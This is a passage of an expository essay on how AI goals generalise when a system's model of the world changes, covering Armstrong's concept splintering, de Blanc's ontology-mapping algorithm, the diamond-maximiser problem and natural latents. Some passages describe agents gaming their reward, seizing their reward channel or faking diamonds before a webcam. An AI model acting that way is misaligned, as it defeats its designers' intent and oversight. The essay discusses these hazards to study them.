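The supervisor who sorted by colour would call the furred red egg a rube because it is red. Only the machine's goal has splintered, so the problem is an unstated preference, and asking the supervisor one question would resolve it. If the supervisor had always thought of rubes as the whole bundle of features, the egg might puzzle the supervisor as much as the machine. Armstrong also distinguishes these two problems, because more feedback solves only the first.

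Armstrong's example of a human concept that has already splintered is honour. It has meant reputation, chastity, nobility of soul, vengeance, credit and a right to precedence, but people in many honour cultures would have felt that it was one definite thing. If Homer had been able to program an AI to increase people's honour, the AI could not have learned from any later fact about the world which of these to increase. Armstrong expects happiness to splinter in the same way. Happy people today tend to have friends, health, a sense of identity and a continuous stream of experience. He is confident that being a carbon-based life form will turn out not to matter. But he thinks there is no answer yet to whether someone without continuity of experience could be happy, because people will have to choose one. Not every choice would be equally good, since a statue of a happy person, for example, is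 clearly not happy.

### Starting from the training model

A machine that extends its goal in small steps can pass through an ambiguity without detecting it. Suppose it perceives only colour, and its reward in the training room counts red objects. When it moves out into the world, where colour and shape vary independently, it keeps counting red objects because its model contains no alternative. By the time it learns to perceive shape, its goal is already to count red objects, including red eggs, so it again finds only one natural extension.

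Neither step splintered the goal. But every red object in the training room was a cube, so if the machine compares its final model directly with that room, "count red objects" and "count cubes" are both natural extensions. The intermediate model ruled out counting cubes only because it had no feature for shape. Armstrong concludes that an AI should always check for splintering against a model of the training environment, not against its own latest extension. Naturalness doesn't carry over through successive extensions, even though an exact refactoring of a refactoring is still a refactoring of the original.

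*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* gives a more everyday case. Someone who has seen only small black dogs and then meets wolves and Saint Bernards might widen "dog" to include both. If they get used to that and later meet every kind of animal, they may end up with a single category for dogs and wolves. If they had instead excluded the Saint Bernards from "dog", they might have ended up with "small dogs". Going straight from small black dogs to the whole animal kingdom would probably have given them the usual concept. One reader found the general point plausible but was not convinced by the dog example, which does rely on a guess about what people would do, unlike the version with colour and shape.

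In the same essay, Armstrong warns against extending a *distinction*, his term for a test that is enough to tell the examples from everything else in the first environment. "Small and black" identifies the dogs there, but in the wider world it would classify black rocks as dogs and exclude white poodles. He wants the machine to extend the set of examples instead, and he thinks neural networks usually fail in new conditions because they extend a distinction.

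Returning to the training model also helps with new features. Suppose the machine learns to detect what is inside the objects, and finds that all the training rubes contained palladium and all the training bleggs contained vanadium. If it then encounters rubes full of vanadium, it can recognise that its goal has splintered along a feature that neither it nor the supervisor knew about during training. The machine needs some way to find out what the training objects contained, so developers would need to keep those objects, or at least records good enough to reconstruct them.

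An AI should keep an intermediate step if it came from people deciding a case that their concept had left open. Their decision is new evidence about the goal and belongs with the training data. After *Causby*, for example, American courts did not go back to the ancient doctrine each time a new aircraft appeared, because the ruling had settled part of the question. Armstrong's rule is best understood as a warning about extensions that the machine made by itself.

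In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes reaches the same problem when he considers limiting how far later learning can change an agent's desires. This helps prevent the agent from learning to game its reward. But its goals can then depend on the order of its experiences, and it has to extrapolate the concepts it already had, a problem for which Byrnes offers no solution.

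### Features that never changed

Because every face in the happiness photographs was human, cheerful robots would satisfy some refactorings of that goal. Armstrong suggests a *feature-preserving* reward, which also penalises environments that would have been improbable in training. The penalty is based on log Q(e), where Q(e) is the environment's probability under the training model. This logarithm is close to zero for ordinary situations and very negative for bizarre ones.

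He first combines the penalty with the reward as (max R − R) · log Q(e), where max R is the highest reward available. This doesn't work, because the penalty disappears when the reward reaches its maximum, which is where protection is most needed. For example, suppose happiness scores run up to 1. A world of fairly happy people scores 0.9 and has a probability of 0.1 under the training model, while a world of robots scores 1 and has a probability of one in a billion. The world of people gets 0.1 × (−2.3) = −0.23, and the world of robots gets 0 × (−20.7) = 0, which is better.

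Armstrong allows for other forms, and adding the penalty works better. With R + α log Q(e) and α = 0.1, the people score 0.67 and the robots −1.07, but in this example the robots score higher again if α is below about 0.005. The result also depends on how finely the model describes the world. If the description includes the position of every leaf, any particular afternoon is extremely improbable. Armstrong therefore proposes grouping similar environments, which requires deciding what counts as similar.

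The larger problem is that the penalty forbids too much. If the date is a feature, every moment after training has a probability of zero. If everyone in the training photographs came from one town, the AI would be penalised for a world with anyone else in it. Armstrong agrees that the reward is almost certainly too restrictive to use as it stands. One improvement is to add examples, such as pictures of robots labelled "not happy", so that the background feature becomes one that varies. Another is to list features that may change without penalty, such as the date, and correlated features that may stop occurring together. For example, Armstrong would let a medical AI trained on healthy people separate working digestion from brain activity and concentrate on brain activity. He adds that each such permission creates new ways to go wrong.

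Both improvements need someone who already knows which features matter. He imagines an automatic taxi that learns from expert drivers. In all its examples the passengers survived and the car was yellow, so it has no basis for giving the passengers' survival priority over the car's colour. Features that vary cause a similar difficulty. Successfully treated cancer patients live longer than other patients, but they also complain more about pain and pay more tax. An AI that tried to increase everything that goes along with a cure would try to increase complaints too, unless its designers had excluded them.

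### What "natural" leaves open

The repaired definition depends on which refactorings are simple, which depends on how the model describes a new feature. Armstrong says it makes a big difference whether the feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures". To see why, suppose an agent manages the comfort of an office. During training, the office was always between 10°C and 20°C, and people were happier the warmer it was, with a score of 0 at 20°C and −10 at 10°C. The agent then acquires a sensor.

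If the sensor shows the temperature T, the simplest rule that fits is T − 20. If it shows the distance D from a normal 20°C, the simplest rule is −D. The two rules give identical values throughout the training range, but at 35°C the first gives +15 and the second −15. The first agent will therefore heat the office as much as it can, while the second will hold it at 20°C. The second agent can't represent the first rule because its sensor gives the same reading at 5°C and 35°C, so it won't detect any splintering. This is harmless here only because whoever built the sensor already knew what temperature people like.

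Which categories are natural also depends on what exists, and a powerful agent can change what exists. In *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*, Armstrong imagines a genetic engineer who creates "panguens", a large family of mostly mammalian animals that waddle, swim, live in the cold and can interbreed with penguins. In that world it would be natural to class penguins with the panguens rather than with the birds. A more worrying case is an AI that builds tiny robots with painted smiles. "Smiling, with the right hormones" separates happy people quite well from everything that exists now, but not from everything an AI could build. A commenter suggested defining categories by descent, since penguins will always have bird ancestors whatever anyone creates later. Another participant doubted that this would stop an AI from making smiling faces copied from real people, since those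 faces would in a sense be causally descended from humans.

Starting from the training model gives some protection because the agent can't change the examples it has already seen, though it can still change the environment to which it extends them.

Another criticism is that the formalism covers too little of what ordinary classifiers do. If a network trained on black cats and white dogs is shown a white cat, the input is outside its training distribution, but its model hasn't changed. Formally, this is still a refinement, with the same features and a larger E. But an ordinary classifier keeps no explicit E to enlarge, so the theory describes what has gone wrong without giving the classifier a way to detect it.

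Armstrong also restated the framework in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations between them. In *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a category theorist found the objects reasonable but the transformations too loosely specified for deeper analysis. For example, a transformation records only whether situations in two models are compatible, while the models themselves contain probabilities. Without an agreed definition of the transformations, there is little to prove theorems about, though the category theorist hoped that a better definition might eventually yield guarantees for some methods and impossibility results for others. Armstrong's *Generalised models* measures how far two models' probability distributions diverge. This shows how much the predictions have changed, but a discovery such as the palladium could make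 extensions of the goal disagree without changing any old prediction.

Armstrong told AXRP that the formalism is so general that it is easy to construct toy worlds where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, and that he didn't know whether it was useful except as a thinking tool. He thinks experiments should determine how hard it is to extend real human values.

### The blockchain objection

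Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, asked him how a machine would rule out absurd extensions. Many things reach new values every day, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that only grows. For any goal, there is an alternative that agrees with it until the blockchain reaches a certain length and then reverses. Does this mean that goals are splintering all the time?

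Armstrong accepted that the number of possible extensions is huge and growing, but said that the number of acceptable ones is not. An AI could avoid choosing between extensions by combining them in a way that gives each one diminishing returns. A goal of making paperclips and a goal of human flourishing combine quite well, since a large universe has room for plenty of both.

Filan replied that this fails when the candidate extensions are opposites. If it is good for his bank balance to be high under one extension and low under the other, nothing is good under both. Armstrong granted that directly opposed goals can't be combined, but he expected odd extensions to cancel out. For every extension in which people suddenly stop valuing human life, there is another in which they value it twice as much, and there is no reason to prefer either.

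Let k be the factor by which the value of human life changes when the next block arrives. The average of k = 0 and k = 2 is 1, so the value stays the same. But Filan pointed out that one could equally average k = 1 and k = −1 to get 0, and the AI would then stop caring about human life. Averaging "half as much" and "twice as much" would give 1.25. The average equals the old value only if the candidates are weighted to balance around it, but keeping the old value is what the averaging was meant to justify.

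Armstrong then compared the problem to induction about facts, which also requires a prior, and named two possible sources for one. The first is complexity, which he didn't want to rely on too heavily. The second is the rest of human psychology. People's other values don't reverse without a reason, and if asked, people would say they don't want them to. These *meta-preferences* (preferences about one's own preferences) would count against any extension that reversed.

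This works well for the blockchain case, because nearly everyone agrees about it. It helps less with serious cases, because meta-preferences are also concepts that people formed in familiar conditions, and they can splinter too. Armstrong came close to conceding this when he remarked that judging whether a value has been extended "well" depends on values that someone also has to extend. His example of a success is the route from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Most people now would agree, but they judge it using the concept of equality which that process produced.

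He also thought critics paid too much attention to choosing between extensions. In his view, one of the bigger challenges is including the right extension among the candidates, and an AI that hesitates between videos of happy people and actual happy people has already solved most of the problem. He regarded asking a human as a stopgap for present systems. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm called ACE that generates candidate extensions by finding more than one reward that fits the training data.

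### From concept extrapolation to value generalisation

Armstrong has since renamed the project *value generalisation*. *Value generalisation 2* distinguishes three kinds. In naive generalisation, a system applies its current categories to new cases. In guided generalisation, people keep correcting it. In explicit generalisation, the system extends concepts robustly without needing those corrections. Armstrong wants explicit generalisation built into the AI's goals from the beginning, because an AI that could only work out how people would extend their values might pursue something else.

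*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) divides the task into three components. The AI must recognise that its situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to its values. It must then establish which features to base its decision on. Finally, it must decide, then repeat the process to criticise and improve the decision, with outside feedback where possible.

The second component is a new form of the old problem of natural features. According to legend, when Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. The onlookers could all see that it was a chicken. In Armstrong's description of the same scene, Diogenes grips a small pale fellow by the neck and argues that he is too stupid to be human. Given those features, the sensible conclusion is that the fellow is human. When Armstrong gave this description to a Claude model, it classified the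 fellow as human, and its response included a recommendation that the objector use a chicken instead. A commenter objected that the onlookers could see the bird, while the model had only a few misleading words. This is a fair criticism of the test as a comparison with people, but it also supports the point that the choice of features largely determines the answer.

Armstrong also explains why he expects values to be harder to extend than beliefs. Science could refine the concept of heat and discard vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force, because observations showed which concepts were useful. An AI with the goal "avoid human suffering" can't discard suffering when its model of the world no longer needs the concept. It has to replace the concept, and even unlimited observation wouldn't determine the replacement. He concludes that work on extending values will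 make AIs better at extending beliefs too, and so more capable, but that work on beliefs is unlikely to help with values. He regards this as a real danger and a reason to do the work early, on weaker systems.

The 2026 plan is to produce benchmarks and solve toy problems, but it still does not define "natural". Armstrong says the case for the plan rests on a judgement call that such different problems belong under one heading and that it makes sense to tackle them together. The repainted car, the tampered sensor and the meaning of honour all fit the definition of splintering, but this is weak evidence that one method will solve them all, because the definition was built to fit almost anything. Armstrong's test is to attempt the project and see whether it breaks up into unconnected problems.

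## Carrying a goal over to a replaced model of the world

Armstrong's definition of a refactoring assumes there is a map q from the environments of the new model to those of the old one. For gases, the map is obvious because it only drops the molecular volume. After an ontology shift, the agent has to find the map itself. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described an algorithm that finds such a map for very small models.

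De Blanc calls the problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent's utility function assigns numbers to the states of its ontology. If the agent adopts an ontology with different states, none of the new states has a utility, so the agent can't compare plans until it has translated its goal. Sotala's boxed AI faces this problem when it learns quantum mechanics. De Blanc's example is an agent with a classical model of physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so programmers can write the goal in terms of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined, and may not appear at all.

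De Blanc hoped to resolve such crises before anyone turned the agent on. Programmers would specify a family of possible ontologies and write a utility function for one they understood. A program would then translate that function into all the others. The paper simplifies this to one old ontology, O₀, and one new one, O₁.

### Matching two models by their structure

The method applies to *finite-state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists these probabilities. The agent then gets a sensor reading, whose probability depends on the current state. Another matrix, A, lists the probabilities of the readings.

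The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It is *stochastic*, meaning that it can assign one new state to several old states with different probabilities. Composing the old utility function with φ gives each new state the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ U₀(i) · φ(i, j),

where j is a new state and i runs over the old ones.

The result then depends on φ, which de Blanc wants to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are *isomorphic*, or identical apart from the labels, φ should pair up the corresponding states, and if they are nearly isomorphic, it should nearly do so. The algorithm therefore looks for the φ that comes closest to an exact pairing, and for a second map from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

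In computer science, two models are related by *bisimulation* if either can simulate the other. One can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model's terms with φ, applying the action there, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. This should match the new model's own prediction. The same method should work in the other direction, and both models should give the same sensor readings.

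They will seldom agree exactly, so de Blanc measures the mismatch with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If P is the true distribution over outcomes k and Q is the approximation, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) · ln(P(k) / Q(k)).

This is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as Q assigns less probability to what happens. If one outcome is certain, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that Q assigned to it. The divergence is then 0.69 if Q assigned that outcome a probability of one half, and infinite if Q assigned it zero.

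The algorithm minimises the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where each D adds up the divergences for all the starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, but de Blanc's explanation describes this version.) To find the maps, de Blanc used *hill climbing*, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the total.

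### The corridor

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

The best of ten runs produced the following φ. Each column shows which old places a new place might correspond to.

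| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new model correspond to the ends of the old one, and so do the places next to them. The new middle place is about equally likely to be the old second or third place.

If the agent's goal gave a utility of 1 to some old places and 0 to the rest, its new utilities are the sums of the matching rows:

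| Old goal | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either middle place | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| Third place | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of De Blanc's agent, to stand at the right end, carries over intact to the new model. The goal of standing anywhere except at an end also carries over, apart from a rounding error.

The goal of standing in the third place, which de Blanc doesn't discuss, translates less well. The new third place has a utility of only 0.496, while the fourth has a utility of 1. The translation has turned "third place" into something like "next to the right end". That may be what the programmers wanted, if they chose the third place because it was next to a window at the right end. But if they chose it because it was two steps from a door at the left end, the agent will now stand in the wrong place.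 Programmers with either reason would have written the same utility function, with a 1 for the third place and a 0 for the others, so no method that uses only this function and the two models can satisfy both.

The figure of 0.496 also doesn't show that the goal has become ambiguous. The agent would expect the same utility if it were unsure which of two old places it was in, but here it knows where it is and is unsure what the goal means. Armstrong would call this splintering and want the agent to notice it. But once φ has averaged the two meanings, the agent has an ordinary utility function and no reason to ask anyone which meaning is right. For example, it would rather stay in the third place than take a gamble with a 40% chance of the fourth place and a 60% chance of an end.

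Even the best match simulates the new corridor poorly around its middle. Suppose the agent steps right from the new third place to the fourth. Predicting this step through the old model gives the fourth place a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36, a log loss of about 1.02, and gives the right end 0.496. De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true at the ends, but the new third place comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, less than for either of its neighbours.

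### Limits of the method

De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and meant to open the discussion. It assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, so it can't yet handle an agent that gains a new sensor, such as a carbon monoxide detector. It also doesn't handle continuous models or models whose time steps have different lengths.

Hill climbing stops when no small change helps, even if a very different pair of maps would be better. De Blanc's program found several such stopping points in a problem with only nine states. An agent's goal could therefore depend on the random numbers the search started from.

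The method also becomes much harder to carry out as the number of states grows. The two maps for the corridor contain 40 numbers. A model with 30 two-valued features has more than a billion states, and a single map between two such models would contain more than 10¹⁸ numbers. De Blanc acknowledges that the method isn't practical for large ontologies and leaves open how to match larger models that have some internal structure.

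A deeper assumption is that the two models will resemble each other because both describe the same reality. That is reasonable when the models are corridors of four and five places, but less so when one describes atoms and the other quantum fields. The essay *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes the paper as a preliminary attempt and raises the broader question of which changes to a model's variables leave its answers unchanged and which are harmful.

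Faster computers and better searches would remove some of these limits, but they wouldn't help the programmers who cared about the door. The quantity that the algorithm minimises doesn't depend on the utility function, so two agents with the same pair of models get the same φ even if their utility functions differ. The differences that matter most to people may have very little effect on the structure.

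### Goals about observations

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of the agent's observations, because these stay the same when its theories change. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, does this. It considers every computable explanation of its observations and tries to maximise the numbers that arrive in its reward channel.

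De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. Nate Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, adds that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind would behave as intended only until it gained decisive control of its reward channel. Giving AIXI a goal about pictures has the same drawback. If its goal were for its webcam to show diamonds, it could put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

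There is also no obvious way to make AIXI pursue actual diamonds. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* points out that AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its observations. One of them might contain a model of the world accurate down to the atom, but programmers wouldn't know how the program represented atoms or where to look for them.

Bill Hibbard, who had earlier proposed machines that would value happy faces, took the opposite approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and then computes utility from the model, which removes the incentive to delude itself with false observations. But nobody knows in advance what the learned model will contain, so the designers have to write the utility function as specifications. The agent must then match these to structures in whatever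 model it learns, which brings back the translation problem.

### Finding the carbon atoms

Soares calls this the *ontology identification problem*. In the example, programmers train a system to produce diamond, which they define as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. They know about atoms but not what is inside them. They label training outcomes by the amount of diamond in each, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model. The system then develops a nuclear model of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, so the tool no longer finds any carbon.

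The system may keep working. If it is 99.9999% sure of nuclear physics, every plan scores zero under that theory, so its choices depend entirely on the one-in-a-million chance that carbon atoms are fundamental. It would give up any amount of real diamond for a slight gain in the case that is almost certainly false.

Arbital describes another version in which the agent can consider only universes made of pre-nuclear atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available explanation is that its universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation. An agent that considers quantum universes impossible behaves the same way as one that believes in them but values them all equally, so adding the right physics to the agent's hypotheses wouldn't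 be enough to fix its goal.

People want the agent to conclude that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms it was looking for. Soares suggests that the agent might infer what the programmers had labelled, using the methods it uses to build its model of the world. When it got a better model, it could reattach the labels to the training data. This resembles Armstrong's rule that an agent should always extend its goal from the training model. Soares thinks formalising the idea will require new insights, particularly about models that describe the world at several levels, since people seldom think about everyday objects atom by atom. A related hope is that good models share certain quantities, called natural latents, whatever else they contain.

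Arbital lists other possible methods. A program could search each new model for anything that fits a description of carbon, such as something that binds to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Either search might return several candidates, in which case Arbital suggests that the agent ask its programmers about them. But if the agent's concept of a programmer involves carbon atoms, it might no longer be able to find any programmers in the new model.

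One commenter on the article argued that the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because it tempts people to define the goal by hand in a fixed ontology. A system that had learned from experience what a programmer was could use the same ability after its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about programmers would help it work out the new physics. This is a good answer to the worry that a capable system won't know what has become of diamonds or programmers, but a system can know this and still have a goal that refers to something else. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

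Translating the goal can also require a choice that discoveries about the world can't settle. For example, a carbon-14 atom forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so someone has to decide whether it counts towards the amount of diamond. This question couldn't arise before nuclear physics. Arbital compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to deal with whole human minds, but now they know that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will determine whether chimpanzees are people, even if nobody intended it to.

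Such changes can happen without new physics. Arbital predicts that an agent will find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change people's categories just by being widely used. Whether a person or a machine wrote a text became an ethical question once millions of people were generating text with AI. The paper says that "helpfulness" is a different concept in a world with AI-generated misinformation, rather than the same concept with different statistics. That seems too strong as a general rule, because someone who wants true answers may want exactly what they wanted before and only need new ways of getting them. "Authorship" is a better example, because people may have to decide how much of a text a person must write to be its author.

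### Rescuing the utility function

People also find that their values refer to things missing from their best theories. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

Yudkowsky imagines that people value warmth for its own sake, and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing fast particles doesn't make anyone feel warm. They could conclude that heat doesn't exist and mourn its loss, or that heat has been moving particles all along, so warm water is still warm and still good. He points out that "there is really no such thing as heat" sounds factual but contains the value judgement that heat is only worth having if it is a basic ingredient of the universe.

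Consistency doesn't require anyone to accept the rule. An agent that stopped valuing warmth would be consistent, and it would have no wish to value warmth again and be unmoved by arguments for doing so. An agent that valued the motion of particles would be equally consistent. The argument for the rule is meant for people who are still confused, and it relies on their sense that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing. The diamond agent's designers would therefore have to build the rule into it, because an agent that can't find any carbon isn't making a logical error that more intelligence would correct.

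The rule is only a default, because the old concept may have covered several things. For example, people might have valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one kind of warmth before learning that the two have little in common physically. They might then go on valuing both, or come to feel differently about one of them.

It is also unclear how much of the old view to rescue. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had built a moral theory on the goodness of caloric. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it more appealing to return to the feeling for warmth that came before the theory and rebuild from there. De Blanc's algorithm receives only the finished utility function, so it can't do this and would look for the closest match to caloric.

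Going back also has a drawback, since many of the beliefs that people value most came after mistakes too. Yudkowsky's example is the principle that all sapient beings should have rights. Babies aren't born with it, and Christian beliefs about souls helped produce the opposition to slavery. Someone who thought those beliefs were false and discarded everything that came from them might lose the principle as well. Yudkowsky considers several policies reasonable, from keeping moral theories wherever possible to keeping only the original feelings, and doesn't choose between them.

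### Preferences over events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski traces the crisis to the assumption that a utility function must assign numbers to complete physical descriptions of the universe. Any agent that makes this assumption has to rewrite its utility function whenever its model of physics changes. If the agent values beauty, its utility function must contain a procedure for detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

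To show that an agent can do without this assumption, Demski uses a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which probabilities and utilities belong to *events*, such as "there is a diamond in the vault". An event needn't describe everything, and there may be no complete descriptions at all, because one can always add more detail. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. The utilities only have to fit together. If X and Y can't both be true, then

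U(X or Y) = (P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

An agent of this kind can learn nuclear physics without losing its goal. "There is a diamond in the vault" is still an event, with the same utility as before, even if the agent can now describe diamonds in much more detail.

But the rule doesn't determine how to value the new details. Suppose the event has a utility of 10, and the agent learns that 1% of such diamonds consist of carbon-14. The rule requires 0.99 × U(carbon-12) + 0.01 × U(carbon-14) = 10. Giving both kinds a utility of 10 satisfies this, but so does giving carbon-12 diamonds 10.1 and carbon-14 diamonds 0.1. With the second pair of values, an agent that could choose what its diamonds were made of would avoid carbon-14 almost entirely. A refactoring is similarly unconstrained outside the old situations.

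The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy agreed in a review of Demski's essay that ontology is a real problem, but thought the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offered only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language the agent uses to describe events and how its observations change the utilities of those events, and then prove something useful about the result. Demski's position rests more on *logical induction*, in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through a set of bets. Kosoy was not convinced that this would provide the missing parts. The agent also needs to believe that the diamonds it cares about are made of nuclei with six protons, and the essay doesn't explain how it would come to believe this.

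### Formal work since 2020

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021) attaches value to computations instead of physical states. Each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms, but all hypotheses refer to the same set of computer programs. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* determines from a hypothesis which of these programs the universe is running, meaning that physical facts depend on their results. The agent's goal concerns only which programs run, so it keeps its meaning when the agent's model of physics changes.

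To build a diamond maximiser, the designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe carries out the computation that simulates it under that theory. Kosoy and Appel accept that different definitions of diamond might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. A harder problem arises if the chosen theory was only roughly right. The universe might never carry out exactly that computation, and it would then contain no diamonds by the agent's standard.

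Their formalism also has a strange consequence, the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make things worse. Death is then the worst outcome for a selfish agent. For an agent that cares about the world, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything that matters, so the agent can't represent a world so full of suffering that its nonexistence would be better. Kosoy and Appel argue that this would seldom affect what an AI did in practice. In a review a year later, one of the two still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The original transform always allows for the possibility that every program is running, while the new one keeps only the cases in which the universe runs as few programs as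 the hypothesis permits.

Leon Lang and Patrick Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a translation between a person's ontology and an AI's. They represent the person's ontology as a function λ that gives the strength of each feature the person cares about in a course of events ξ. The value of ξ is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes the feature:

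G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω),

where ω runs over the features and R(ω) is the person's liking for ω.

The person's feedback reflects what they believe happened, which may differ from λ(ξ). In an earlier experiment that Lang and Forré cite, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If the AI knew what they believed, it could attribute their approval to holding the ball.

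Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when another set of features can replace them. They prove that the substitute set can express every value function compatible with the person's true beliefs if a linear map translates it into the person's features in a way that matches what the person believes about each observation. Like de Blanc's φ, this map runs from the substitute ontology to the one in which the goal makes sense, but it must fit the person's beliefs as well as the structure of the two models.

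The feedback determines the person's values completely only if the beliefs behind it, taken together, also cover everything that could happen in the environment. Suppose an AI has separate features for carbon-12 and carbon-14 diamonds, and everyone who gave it feedback was looking at carbon-12 diamonds. The AI could learn from the feedback how much they valued those diamonds, but the feedback would be consistent with any value for carbon-14 diamonds.

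## Whether a machine's concepts can be matched to human ones

Lang and Forré's result requires a map from the machine's features to the person's, and de Blanc's program searched for a similar map by comparing two models state by state. A good map may not exist. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. If a machine predicted everything a person could but used none of the person's concepts, a goal stated in those concepts might have no counterpart in the machine.

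People can usually match their concepts to each other's fairly easily. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an English speaker and a Chinese speaker need only a one-line dictionary entry to agree on what a horse is. Explaining horses to someone from a place without any would take far longer. A word needs little explanation when both people have similar experience and already divide it into similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model, whatever that model contains.

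### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but infers from what it does observe. Temperature is one example. Suppose a sealed container holds a gas, and let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. The temperature Λ then meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- *Mediation.* For someone who knows the temperature, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
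- *Redundancy.* Either region on its own is enough to work out the temperature.

A latent can meet one condition without the other. In a photograph of a bicycle, almost any small patch of the frame shows its colour, so the colour is redundant. But it doesn't mediate, because neighbouring patches also share the frame's shape and the lighting. A list of every molecule in the container would mediate between the two regions, but nobody could recover the list from one region. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it meets both conditions.

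Their first theorem is that if Λ mediates between some observations and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. When the value of Λ is fixed, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, but Λ′ can still be calculated from either one with the same result. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. The majority side is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always agree unless the coin is close to fair. After seeing one batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the other,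 compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knew the bias would have at most twice that uncertainty about the majority side, or about 0.12 bits.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, the first theorem implies that it is a function of Bob's, no matter what Bob's model looks like. For example, if Alice's latent is temperature, anyone who knew the values of Bob's variables could calculate it, even if Bob has no concept of temperature.

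Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and anything else. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires it to be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂.

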